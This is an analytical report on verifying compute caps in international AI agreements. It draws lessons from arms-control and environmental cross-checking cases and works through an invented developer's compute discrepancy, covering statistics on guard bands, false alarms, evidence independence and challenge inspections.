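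Counting launchers was enough to check claims about missile forces because a missile without a launcher could not threaten anyone. This method does not work well for AI, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but not the capability of the models inside. The calculation about coverage does still apply. A monitor that has examined half of the suitable sites in a country might rule out a large secret programme spread across many of them, but not a single hidden cluster.

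### Iraq's growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological weapons and declare everything connected with them. Iraq said it had never had any and admitted only to a small military research programme, in which ten people at one site had produced ten papers before the work stopped in 1990.

UN Special Commission inspectors looked for evidence outside Iraq. According to the Federation of American Scientists, in autumn 1994 they tried to draw up a material balance, which compares what a state has acquired with what it can account for. In December they asked several governments about sales of biological supplies to Iraq. The news agency JTA, citing intelligence experts quoted in the Times, reports that Israel supplied documents showing that a British company, Oxoid, had sold Iraq ten tons of growth medium during the 1980s.

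Growth medium is the food on which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals need it to diagnose infections, so buying it was perfectly legal. The quantity was the problem. The United Nations (1995) set out the comparison in an April report to the Security Council:

| Iraq's explanation | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| The medium was for hospital laboratories. | Iraq imported nearly 39,000 kg in 1988. By its own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. |
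| The large quantity and packages were a one-off mistake. | Iraq bought more in 1989 and 1990, while its health ministry went on ordering small amounts separately. |
| Rioters destroyed the missing 17 tons in hospitals, along with the records. | Iraq said it had sent none to regions without riots. It never resupplied the damaged hospitals, although it still had plenty in store. |
| Documents showed that a health ministry store had received the medium. | Iraq later admitted that it had "recreated" the documents. |

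At the declared rate of use, Iraq's hospitals would have needed at least 195 years to finish one year's imports of growth medium, which the manufacturer guaranteed for four or five years. The medium arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kg, although diagnostic laboratories normally buy packages of a kilogram or less because it spoils quickly once opened. The large orders did not include the types that hospitals used most.

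Any one of these facts might have had an innocent explanation. But for Iraq's whole account to be true, a purchasing error must have supplied the right materials for growing anthrax and botulinum, in industrial packages, and rioters must then have destroyed both the surplus and the paperwork. The inspectors told the Security Council that the account was unacceptable.

On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme and produced large quantities of two agents, but it still denied putting them into weapons. Its new draft declaration accounted for the missing growth medium, but the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) says the inspectors strongly suspected that Iraq had manipulated the production figures to make the totals balance. By then Iraq knew which total the inspectors were checking. A developer that knows how analysts compare token counts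 with GPU-hours could similarly adjust its figures to make them agree.

In August, General Hussein Kamel, who had supervised Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Within ten days Iraq withdrew its latest declaration and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It blamed Kamel for hiding the information. The admissions confirmed what inspectors had believed for some time, according to a December report from the United Nations (1995). Supplier records had helped force Iraq to admit producing the agents, but it admitted to the weapons only after Kamel defected.

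The same inspectors did worse on chemical weapons. According to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities* (1995), they told the Security Council in June 1995 that the remaining uncertainties about Iraq's chemical and missile programmes did not look like an effort to conceal a continuing programme. Documents they obtained two months later, after Kamel's flight, showed that Iraq's programme for the nerve agent VX had run from at least May 1985 until December 1990. Iraq had declared a programme lasting only from April 1987 to September 1988, with only laboratory-scale production. The inspectors concluded that Iraq had at some point produced VX on an industrial scale. The documents also revealed at least $100 million of undeclared purchases.

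A material balance can also suggest hidden weapons where none exist. In 1999 the inspectors in Iraq reported that they still could not construct one for biological weapons because they had no firm figures for either side of the balance (United Nations, 1999). Their successor, UNMOVIC, reviewed the unresolved questions in 2003, using declarations, suppliers' information, open sources, satellite images and intelligence. Several governments took unaccounted-for material as a sign of hidden weapons, but investigators found no stockpiles after the American-led invasion that year. Iraq had probably destroyed much of the material without keeping proper records, which left a gap in the accounts.

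Records of chip sales are the obvious AI counterpart of the suppliers' records. A country might declare enough AI work to occupy 20,000 chips while exporters' records show that it bought 200,000. The monitor could then ask what the other 180,000 were for without first finding them.

Growing anthrax used up growth medium, so inspectors in Iraq could look for missing medium, but training AI does not use up chips. A developer can use the same chip for permitted and forbidden work, and an inspector will still find it in its rack. A material balance for compute would have to account for chip-hours, which sales records don't show.

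The inspectors also had powers that no AI monitor is likely to get. The Security Council had given them the right to go anywhere in Iraq and question officials, and Iraq needed their approval to end an oil embargo. Even so, Iraq kept giving the same basic account for more than four years.

### Egypt's published experiments

Egypt joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981 and declared its nuclear material to the IAEA the following year. In 2004 the agency found that the declaration was incomplete. The evidence came from current and former officials of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority, who had published documents indicating undeclared nuclear work, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA* (2005).

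The agency's staff compared these publications with Egypt's declarations, raised the matter with Egyptian officials in September 2004 and inspected several facilities. By February 2005 they had identified a series of omissions:

- Egypt had imported 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride and about 9 kilograms of thorium compounds without declaring them.
- It had imported or produced 3 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal.
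- It had conducted 16 undeclared experiments between 1990 and 2003, in which it irradiated small amounts of uranium or thorium in research reactors.
- In 1987 it had tested a pilot plant for separating plutonium and uranium from used fuel, but declared neither the tests nor the material.

The IAEA found no sign of a weapons programme. Egypt said it had interpreted its obligations differently from the agency. It cooperated with the investigation, and the findings up to that point were consistent with its explanation.

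The publications were easier to follow up than the agency's physical evidence. IAEA inspectors had also found traces of nuclear material in samples from shielded rooms used for handling radioactive substances. They asked Egypt about the traces in 2001, and Egypt replied in 2003 that the particles had come from contaminated reactor water. The agency was still analysing that explanation in 2005. A few particles can come from many places, but a state will struggle to give an innocent explanation for an experiment that its own scientists have described carrying out.

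The consequences were mild. The agency's director general called the failures "a matter of concern". Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, argued in *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* (2009) that the breaches by Egypt and South Korea were effectively cases of non-compliance. He also complained that the agency said little about Egypt in its later reports, which gave the false impression that the matter had been resolved. A monitor that publicly raises a discrepancy should also publish the outcome, or other states will make their own guesses about it.

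This is the closest precedent for using research papers and model cards. Scientists in both fields publish to earn credit from colleagues, and they may include a detail without thinking about what it means for a treaty. For example, an AI paper on a new training method might mention an experiment on 20,000 chips at a site the government never declared. The researchers could disclose the site without meaning to report a violation, or even knowing that the declaration exists.

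But Egypt had given the IAEA a formal declaration, so the agency could treat an omission as a breach of a known duty. An AI monitor has no declarations to compare with the papers. Some of the Egyptian experiments were also up to 40 years old when the agency investigated them, whereas an AI model may be obsolete within a year. And AI companies have commercial reasons to review papers before publication. If a monitor exposed a violation through one paper, the other companies would probably review theirs more carefully.

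The IAEA has relied on evidence that was less public in harder cases. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that member states gave the agency satellite images and documents about undeclared enrichment in Iran. Intelligence from governments also led the agency to request a special inspection of North Korea's plutonium production. Scientists in the two countries had no reason to publish the incriminating work.

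### Which nuclear tools could carry over to AI

The IAEA now collects public information routinely. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how the agency's Open Source Information System works:

1. Twice a day, software searches for chosen keywords in news reports, government documents, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts.
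2. It labels each item with the country, the facility and the relevant stage of nuclear fuel production. An AI system also predicts how useful the item will be.
3. An analyst responsible for that country confirms or discards the item and corrects the labels, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day.
4. The agency uses the confirmed items in its annual review of the country's nuclear programme.

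In that review, analysts compare public information with what the state reports and what inspectors find, because a false statement in one source may conflict with something in another.

Krawec examined 24 of the agency's tools and looked for an AI equivalent of each, taking account of technical difficulty, institutions, politics and time. The paper discusses three in detail:

| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility | Main reason |
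|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | A public database of model releases, papers, leaks and chip shipments | High | Nobody needs a government's or developer's permission |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Extra company reports on compute, misuse and outside audits | Medium | Companies must agree to take part |
| Physical Inventory Listing | A confidential list of the chips and other hardware in each data centre | Low | No authority exists to demand it |

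These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much cheating it would catch. Tools that are easier to introduce would generally catch less. Of the three, a hardware inventory would be the most useful for a compute cap but is the hardest to obtain. The database would be cheap and worth building, but a developer could avoid appearing in it by saying nothing.

The IAEA's voluntary scheme also differs from model cards because it supplements mandatory reporting. Participating states provide extra information, such as exports of uranium ore concentrate, and may report quarterly or monthly instead of once a year. The agency can compare these additions with formal declarations and inspection results. At present, there would be no formal declarations or inspection results to compare with an AI company's voluntary report.

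Other recent papers question how well the nuclear comparison applies to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control has depended on physical measurements that experts can validate independently, and that AI has no equivalent test for harmful behaviour before it happens. This objection applies more strongly to a capability ceiling than to a compute cap, since chips and electricity are physical. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips, unlike nuclear material, are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders cannot find them.

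Hiring inspectors and keeping up with changes in AI would also be difficult. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), a study of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, estimates that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Chemical weapons inspection rules from 1997 still largely work, but the paper predicts that AI capabilities will change every 6 to 24 months. An analyst who learned to read model cards under one set of rules might have to retrain before the next treaty review.

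### Returns that nobody has to check

Two existing systems show what tends to happen when states exchange information without inspectors. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, governments agreed in 1986 to send one another annual reports on such things as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added past weapons programmes and current defensive ones. In most years, fewer than half of the parties submitted a report. A small UN office collects the reports but has no authority to check them.

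The Soviet Union submitted declarations that did not reveal the enormous biological weapons programme it was secretly running. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, described the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989, and Russia acknowledged it in 1992.

In September 2001 the New York Times revealed secret biodefence projects that the United States had left out of its declarations, including a small plant built to test how easily terrorists could make biological agents from commercial equipment. As in Egypt, the government disputed the meaning of unreported activity that outsiders had found. American officials maintained that the work was defensive and legal.

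The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms has a better built-in check. Since 1993, states have reported their exports and imports of major weapons such as tanks, combat aircraft and warships, so each transfer should appear twice if both sides report it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) keeps a separate database based on public sources, which researchers can use to look for deliveries that neither government listed.

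Participation in the UN Register of Conventional Arms peaked at 126 states for 2001, about two-thirds of the UN's members. In some years of the 2010s, fewer than 60 reported. Checking an exporter's report against the importer's requires both, so the share of transfers that can be checked falls faster than participation. If exporters and importers each independently have a two-thirds chance of reporting, about 44% of transfers will have both reports. If that chance falls to 30%, only 9% will. The real pattern is less severe because large exporters tend to report more reliably than small importers.

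Even when the exporter and importer both report a transfer, their reports may disagree for innocent reasons. An exporter might count a ship when it leaves in December and an importer when it arrives in January. One government might count an armoured vehicle that the other thinks falls outside the category. SIPRI's database can help, but it often relies on statements by the same governments and manufacturers, so agreement with it is not always independent confirmation.

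States can also stop reporting for political reasons. China stopped in the late 1990s to protest American reports of arms exports to Taiwan, and resumed in 2007. An AI reporting scheme could likewise lose an important member over a dispute unrelated to AI.

These systems resemble current AI disclosures more closely than the Iraqi or Egyptian cases do. AI companies decide whether to publish, they use different definitions, and no one has a duty to resolve disagreements. The arms register, unlike AI disclosures, uses a standard form. An AI monitor could copy the register's two-sided design by comparing what a cloud provider and its customer each report about the same training run, although the two companies could agree on a false figure if both wanted to hide the run.

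### A banned gas in the atmosphere

One of the best examples of cross-checking comes from environmental policy. Under the Montreal Protocol, states agreed to stop producing chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. By 2010, reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero.

Scientists could test that figure without visiting a factory. CFC-11 breaks down in the atmosphere at a known, slow rate, and old foam and refrigerators release more of it. Researchers can use these facts to calculate how quickly its concentration should fall if nobody is making any more. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in Nature in 2018 that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and concluded that someone was probably producing the gas again.

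The global measurements could not identify the source. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. In 2019 Matt Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase in emissions to eastern China. China tightened enforcement, and later measurements showed that global emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

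Atmospheric measurements could test whether declarations were complete, which is rarely possible in arms control. The atmosphere contained emissions from every factory, including any that governments had not reported or did not know existed, so the test did not depend on anyone guessing where to look.

AI training leaves no such trace. It uses electricity and gives off heat, but so do aluminium smelters and data centres that stream films. As the nearest substitute, a monitor could count all the advanced chips that manufacturers produce and subtract those that states declare. Smuggled chips would appear in the difference even if no customs officer had seen them. The count would not show how anyone used the chips, and it would miss any made in a secret factory.

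A similar delay would also be harder to accept in an AI agreement. CFC-11 emissions rose after 2012, but scientists did not report the discrepancy until 2018 or locate much of the source until 2019. Ozone damage builds up slowly enough that a response after six years can still be useful, whereas a violation of an AI limit might matter within months.

### When cross-checking worked

The successful cases had some or all of three useful features: outsiders could count something, they had data that the suspected party did not control, and, in most cases, someone had a right to ask questions.

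| Case | What outsiders could count | Independent data | Right to ask questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interwar warships | Tons, but only roughly | Sightings and attachés' reports | Yes, but no right to measure a ship |
| Soviet missiles | Launchers | Satellite images | None |
| Iraqi biological weapons | Kilograms of growth medium | Suppliers' records | Strong, with sanctions behind it |
| Egyptian nuclear work | Materials and experiments | Scientists' publications and IAEA samples | Yes, with inspections |
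| Biological weapons returns | Laboratories and programmes | Press reports and defectors | Weak |
| UN arms register | Weapons delivered | The other party's return and SIPRI's database | No power to demand an answer |
| CFC-11 | Tonnes of gas | Air measurements | Yes, through the Montreal Protocol |

When a treaty limits objects that can be counted, inspectors can answer a specific question instead of investigating a vague suspicion. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that, under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory for thirteen years and checked that no truck leaving it carried a banned missile. They did not need to judge whether the factory was dangerous. Inspectors could count AI chips in much the same way, but they could not count a model's capability.

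Data can be independent even when it comes from inside the state under investigation. The Egyptian publications were written by people who worked for the state, but they were useful because their writers had a different purpose from the officials who prepared the declaration. For the same reason, papers an AI company wrote before anyone had proposed a limit may be more trustworthy than a statement it issues during a compliance dispute.

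The United States exposed Khrushchev's exaggeration without asking him anything, so a right to ask questions is not always necessary, but it matters much more when the evidence is ambiguous. Iraq's import figures were suspicious, and they became far more so when Iraq claimed that riots had affected exactly the hospitals its explanation depended on. Egypt's answers, by contrast, supported a peaceful explanation. Today, an AI company can ignore an awkward question from a foreign monitor, and the monitor will learn little from its silence.

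Larger falsehoods were also easier to detect. Iraq's imports were about 195 times its hospitals' annual needs, so the inspectors could have been wrong about consumption by a factor of ten and still had a strong case. Germany exceeded its battleship limit by about a fifth, which was within the Admiralty's margin of error. With present methods, a monitor comparing published AI compute figures with outside evidence could expect to catch a discrepancy as large as Iraq's but would probably miss one the size of Germany's.

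## Deciding whether a discrepancy is a violation

Many discrepancies in published AI figures will resemble Germany's overweight battleships more than Iraq's growth medium, so a monitor needs a procedure for cases it cannot settle immediately. A discrepancy is a difference between a claim and other evidence that is larger than the expected error. It is not necessarily a violation, because a company can publish a wrong number about a training run that complied with the agreement. A company can also report a run accurately when that run broke the agreement.

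The procedure starts with steps that are cheap and private:

1. Recheck the arithmetic, including the units and the stages of training that each figure covers.
2. List the innocent explanations and work out what each would mean for the limit.
3. Look for a second source that does not depend on the first.
4. Ask the company or its government a specific question.
5. Request access to records, staff or chips.
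6. Make a finding.

Questioning the company comes fourth because it reveals which figures the monitor is checking. The company could then adjust its other figures to fit, as inspectors suspected Iraq of doing.

### An invented case

Suppose an agreement caps training at 10^26 FLOP and counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Northlake, an invented developer, says in a model card that its new model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP. An analyst finds a supplier's presentation that gives the model 500 billion active parameters, and a recorded talk in which a Northlake engineer mentions 50 trillion training tokens. The usual operation count gives:

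6 × 500 billion × 50 trillion = 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP

This is 2.5 times Northlake's figure and 50% above the cap. A colleague repeats the calculation from the original documents and gets the same answer, so the analyst moves on to innocent explanations:

| Possible explanation | Corrected figure | Did the run comply? |
|---|---|---|
| The model has 200 billion active parameters, and the presentation described another one | 6 × 10^25 | Yes |
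| Northlake prepared 50 trillion tokens but trained on only 20 trillion | 6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Northlake left out reinforcement learning, which took another 5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Only if the agreement ignores later training |
| Northlake counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation | 1.2 × 10^26 | No |

In the last row, Northlake said what it believed was true, but it still broke the cap. An analyst who closed the case after finding an honest reason for the discrepancy would have missed the violation.

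### The chance that Northlake broke the cap

Errors in compute estimates tend to multiply, so it makes sense to measure them as factors. A typical error of a factor of two means that the true figure has about a two-thirds chance of lying between half and double the estimate (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). Epoch AI allows about this much error for its best-documented models, so the assumption is generous for a case built on a presentation and a talk. If the monitor has no prior reason to lean either way,

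chance of a breach = Φ(ln(estimate ÷ cap) ÷ ln(typical error))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For Northlake, ln(1.5) ÷ ln(2) is about 0.58, and the chance is about 72%. A breach is more likely than not, but if the monitor accused every developer in this position, more than a quarter of them would be innocent.

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012) publishes an international guide to judging whether a limit has been broken when measurements are uncertain. In one example, a police radar has a typical error of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only from about 107 km/h. The gap between the limit and the point of action is called a guard band. With a factor-of-two error, a monitor would have to wait for an estimate 8.5 times the cap to be equally sure of a violation.

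Even 95% confidence requires a wide guard band:

| Typical error | Chance of a breach at an estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 | Estimate needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.2 | 99% | 1.35 × 10^26 |
| Factor of 2 | 72% | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Factor of 3.2 | 64% | 6.8 × 10^26 |
| Factor of 8, about Epoch AI's "speculative" label | 58% | 3.1 × 10^27 |

With a guard band, the monitor also misses many real violations. Suppose the typical error is a factor of two and the monitor acts only on estimates above 3.1 × 10^26. It would then catch a developer that used twice the cap about 26% of the time. A developer would have to use nearly ten times the cap for the monitor to have a 95% chance of catching it.

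The 72% figure also assumes that the monitor had no prior expectation about the size of the run. By Bayes' rule, the probability should be lower if the monitor has good reason to think that most developers stay well under the cap. If the monitor expected runs of around 3 × 10^25 FLOP, give or take a factor of three, the same estimate would imply a 46% chance of a breach.

### Where to set the cap

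With a factor-of-two error, a cap of 10^26 divides outside estimates into three zones:

| Outside estimate | What the monitor can conclude |
|---|---|
| Below 3.2 × 10^25 | At least 95% likely that the developer complied |
| 3.2 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^26 | Neither compliance nor a breach, at 95% confidence |
| Above 3.1 × 10^26 | At least 95% likely that the developer broke the cap |

The middle zone covers almost a tenfold range. Negotiators could respond by setting the legal cap lower than the level they fear. If they wanted an estimate of 10^26 to prove a breach with 95% confidence, they would set the cap at 3.2 × 10^25. That would forbid some training runs they consider safe and require inspectors to look for smaller clusters.

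A better arrangement would keep the cap at 10^26 and add an inspection line at 3.2 × 10^25. A developer whose estimate fell between the two would have broken no rule but would have to show its records. JCGM distinguishes between rules that accept an item only when it is clearly within the limit and rules that reject it only when it is clearly outside. This arrangement would use the first kind to decide which developers must show their records and the second to decide which have broken the agreement. Under either kind, a guard band reduces one type of mistake but increases the other. Only better measurement reduces both, so access to records would help a monitor more than a carefully chosen cap.

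### When the errors all point the same way

The formula assumes that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. This assumption proved important for the United States under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves, and the Reagan administration alleged that several tests were likely violations.

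*Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) argued that the accusations were wrong because analysts had not properly allowed for differences between the two countries' test sites. An explosion at the main Soviet site sent out stronger seismic waves than an equal one in Nevada. Seismic magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so a magnitude that was 0.3 too high would more than double the estimated yield. A year later, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reported that studies of many explosions together indicated that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with the treaty.

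Sceptics still thought the treaty was unverifiable. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reports their argument that, with a factor-of-two uncertainty, a 150-kiloton test would occasionally look like a 300-kiloton one. But a government planning to cheat would face the same uncertainty, because the other side's instruments might show a 300-kiloton test as 150 or 600. Van der Vink and Paine accuse opponents of a test ban of misrepresenting the uncertainties and then treating them as a fatal flaw.

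Estimates of AI compute could have a similar bias. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Sam McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he cannot see their data. If he is right, an estimate that assumes ordinary efficiency will be too high for Claude, much as a formula based on Nevada tests overestimated Soviet ones. Suppose estimates of Northlake's compute are usually twice the true figure. The monitor should then halve its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, which lowers the chance of a breach from 72% to 34%.

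Checking a method against a known case can reveal a bias that more estimates made in the same way would not. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other side's test site, which helped them calibrate their seismic estimates. An AI developer could similarly open the full records of one old training run, so that outsiders could see how far off their methods were for that company.

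### What counts as a second source

Anthropic's December figure appears in many places. IT之家 attributes it to McCandlish, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes it to Kaplan, and backslashN discussed it on LessWrong. Everything in these reports about training compute comes from records that only Anthropic holds, so they count as one source, even though they are in two languages and name two executives. An analyst can check whether reports are independent by asking whether a single mistake or lie could have made them all wrong.

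Databases can hide the same problem. When a developer's paper reports training compute, Epoch AI enters that figure directly into its database, so a match between the two shows only that the number was copied correctly. The database records how Epoch AI obtained each figure, and an analyst should check this before counting an entry as confirmation.

Research built on a database is no more independent than the database itself. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, compares Epoch AI's compute estimates with METR's time horizons. An analyst might use the resulting trend to infer a model's training compute from its time horizon. The result would look like a new estimate, but it would still contain any systematic error in Epoch AI's figures.

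*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) lists five kinds of evidence that a state can collect without the suspect's permission: satellite and heat images, whistleblowers, energy use, customs data and financial records. A developer can evade each one, for example by placing a data centre inside a power plant or buying chips through shell companies, but evading all five at once is harder.

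Suppose the monitor obtains electricity records showing that Northlake's training site used 150 gigawatt-hours during the run. An H100 chip with its share of servers and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so that much electricity would power about 109 million chip-hours. At 30% to 50% utilisation, the chips could have performed between 1.2 × 10^26 and 1.9 × 10^26 operations. The middle of that range is again about 1.5 × 10^26.

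This estimate uses neither the supplier's presentation nor the engineer's talk. If it also has a typical error of a factor of two and the errors are independent, the chance of a breach rises from 72% to about 80%. The increase is small because both estimates are close to the cap. The monitor would need eight independent estimates of 1.5 × 10^26 to reach 95%, and it is unlikely to find that many. The site might also have done other work during those months, which would make the electricity figure too high.

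A single insider who had seen the training logs could tell the monitor which row of the table was true. Wasil and colleagues cite the US SEC, which paid three whistleblowers $83 million after they helped it reach a $415 million settlement with Merrill Lynch. Rewards can also attract false allegations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone can confirm the allegation independently.

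### False alarms

A monitor will check many models, so even a careful test will sometimes point to an innocent developer. Suppose it screens 40 compliant models, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It should expect two false alarms, and the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%

If the monitor treated every alarm as a violation, it would almost certainly wrongly accuse someone in the first round. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030 if present trends continue. An agreement would change those trends, but a monitor that screened 200 compliant models at the same error rate would expect ten false alarms.

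The 5% rate is the share of compliant models that trigger an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. Suppose the monitor screens 40 compliant models and two violators, and catches each violator with a probability of 60%. It would expect two false alarms and 1.2 true ones, so more than 60% of its alarms would be false.

With a factor-of-two error and a threshold of 3.1 × 10^26, the false-alarm rate is 5% for a model trained exactly at the cap, but only about 0.4% for one trained with half the permitted compute. A cap gives developers a reason to train just below it, much as navies built battleships close to the 35,000-ton treaty limit, so a monitor should plan for a false-alarm rate close to 5%.

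A monitor could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. But to keep the chance of any false alarm among 40 models at the cap to 5%, it would have to ignore estimates below about eight times the cap, and it would miss most violations. A second test is usually better. JCGM gives the example of laboratories that screen farm animals for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter that also occurs naturally. If a reading is above the permitted level with 95% confidence, the laboratory treats the sample as suspect and runs a confirmation procedure. If a monitor's second test were independent and also had a 5% false-alarm rate, the expected number of false findings among 40 models at the cap would fall from two to 0.1.

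### Asking questions and requesting access

At 80%, the monitor has good reason to contact Northlake's government. A general question about compliance would probably get only a vague assurance, so the monitor should ask for facts that distinguish between the possible explanations: the number of active parameters, the tokens processed at each stage, and whether a multiplication and an addition count as one operation or two.

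Baker and colleagues set out five increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous evidence. For Northlake, they might look like this:

| Response | Northlake's case | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | A joint commission of experts asks for the missing figures | The answer comes from the suspect |
| Focused investigation | Inspectors check more of Northlake's chips, jobs and staff than usual | It costs too much to do everywhere |
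| More intrusive checks | Selected people read the training logs and, if necessary, the code | Inspectors may learn trade secrets |
| Precautionary pause | Northlake switches off some or all of its clusters | High cost, and no effect on hidden clusters |
| Partial penalty | Other parties impose part of the normal penalty without full proof | The developer may be innocent |

Focused investigations also give honest companies a reason to keep good records, since sloppy records lead to repeat inspections. A pause is much more expensive than an investigation. If Northlake has 50,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour, switching them off would cost about $2.4 million a day in chip time alone. Baker and colleagues reserve pauses for extreme cases. A pause makes little sense once the training run has ended, unless the monitor fears what the company will do next.

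Partial penalties are meant for a party that commits many small violations, each too ambiguous to prove. If five runs each had a 72% chance of being a breach, and the errors were independent, the chance that all five complied would be about 0.2%. A monitor that judged each run separately would miss this pattern. But if the monitor's method overestimates the company's compute, the same bias affects all five estimates, and the pattern may not be evidence of a breach.

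Suppose Northlake's government agrees to let inspectors read the training logs. They find that the model has 500 billion active parameters but trained on only 40 trillion of the 50 trillion tokens Northlake had prepared. The run took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Northlake reported half this figure because it counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation. If the logs have a typical error of 5%, the chance that the run broke the cap is above 99.9%. If inspectors had made the same estimate without access to the logs, with a factor-of-two error, the chance would have been only 60%.

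The finding should be that the run exceeded the cap by 20%. The false figure in the model card was not itself a breach, because the agreement did not require Northlake to publish one, and the logs contain no sign of an attempt to hide anything. The other parties can take that into account when they decide how to respond.

### Comparing the costs of two mistakes

When the monitor cannot get access, it must decide how sure it needs to be before calling a discrepancy a violation. A missed violation might let one country gain a dangerous capability while others hold back, and it would encourage further cheating. A false accusation could discredit the monitor, give other countries an excuse to ignore its next warning, and make the accused country leave the agreement.

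If the costs could be put on one scale, the monitor should make a finding when

chance of a breach > F ÷ (F + M)

where F is the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of a missed violation. If the two are equally bad, it should act above 50%. A threshold of 95% makes sense only if a false accusation is 19 times as bad as a missed violation. That might be reasonable for a small excess over a cautious cap. It would be hard to defend if the model could help someone to cause a catastrophe.

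The required confidence should also depend on what the monitor plans to do next. A private question does little harm to an innocent developer, so a 10% chance of a breach may be enough to justify asking it. Sanctions need much stronger evidence. The monitor should state these thresholds before it has a suspect, because governments will otherwise argue for whichever threshold suits their view of the country involved.

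### Why states leave challenge inspections unused

Northlake's government cooperated, but other governments might not, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for such cases. Under Article IX, any party can request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, declared or undeclared, and the suspected state has no legal right to refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can block a request that is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

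This voting rule favours inspection. Blocking a request takes 31 votes, so the requesting state needs only 11 members who won't vote to block. If the council instead had to approve each inspection by a simple majority, 21 members could stop it.

Even so, no state had requested a challenge inspection when *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argued that the United States should be the first. American, British and French forces had bombed three Syrian sites in April 2018 after a chemical attack on Douma. Greengarden counted 12 council members, including those three countries, that would probably have supported an inspection instead.

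States have several reasons to hesitate:

- The request must explain the grounds for suspicion, which could expose intelligence sources. This may be why the United States accused Iran of making chemical weapons in 2000 but never requested an inspection.
- The suspect might demand an inspection in return.
- If inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim that they have proved its innocence.

Delaying an inspection makes it more likely that inspectors will find nothing wrong. In January 2017 inspectors gave Syria ten days' notice of a routine visit to its Barzah research centre. Syria postponed the visit on security grounds, and the inspectors did not get in until late February. On a second visit in November they saw nothing inconsistent with the convention, but the United States and its allies bombed the site five months later. In a challenge inspection, the suspected state can also dispute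 the boundary of the site for several days, and if the two sides can't agree, the boundary that state proposed becomes final. An AI developer would need much less time than that to delete a training log.

States also disagree about whether they must consult each other before requesting an inspection. Article IX says they should try to resolve doubts by consultation "whenever possible". China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must first exhaust every form of consultation. The European Union replies that negotiators deliberately weakened the wording from "shall" to "should, whenever possible". An AI agreement should settle this by setting a deadline for answers, after which the monitor may request access whatever the suspect has said. Baker and colleagues add that an agreement could count refusing to cooperate as a violation in itself.

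### Automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as a patron. Syria seems to fit this explanation only partly. Russia vetoed proposed sanctions and an extension of the international inquiry that had blamed the Syrian government for attacks, but it could not have vetoed a challenge inspection, because the Executive Council has no vetoes. Russia's protection mattered more after an investigation, when it could dispute the findings and prevent punishment. Patronage also cannot be the whole explanation, because no one had requested a challenge inspection against states without a powerful patron either.

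The problem would be worse under an AI agreement because the most likely suspects would be the United States and China, and each could veto Security Council action against itself without relying on a patron. Smaller states that depend on American or Chinese chips would also hesitate to accuse them.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose letting data start an inspection, so that no government has to make an accusation. A permanent monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with data that companies volunteer. An unexplained anomaly above a set threshold would automatically trigger an inspection of the site. Inspections could also take place at a state's request, or routinely at the largest facilities.

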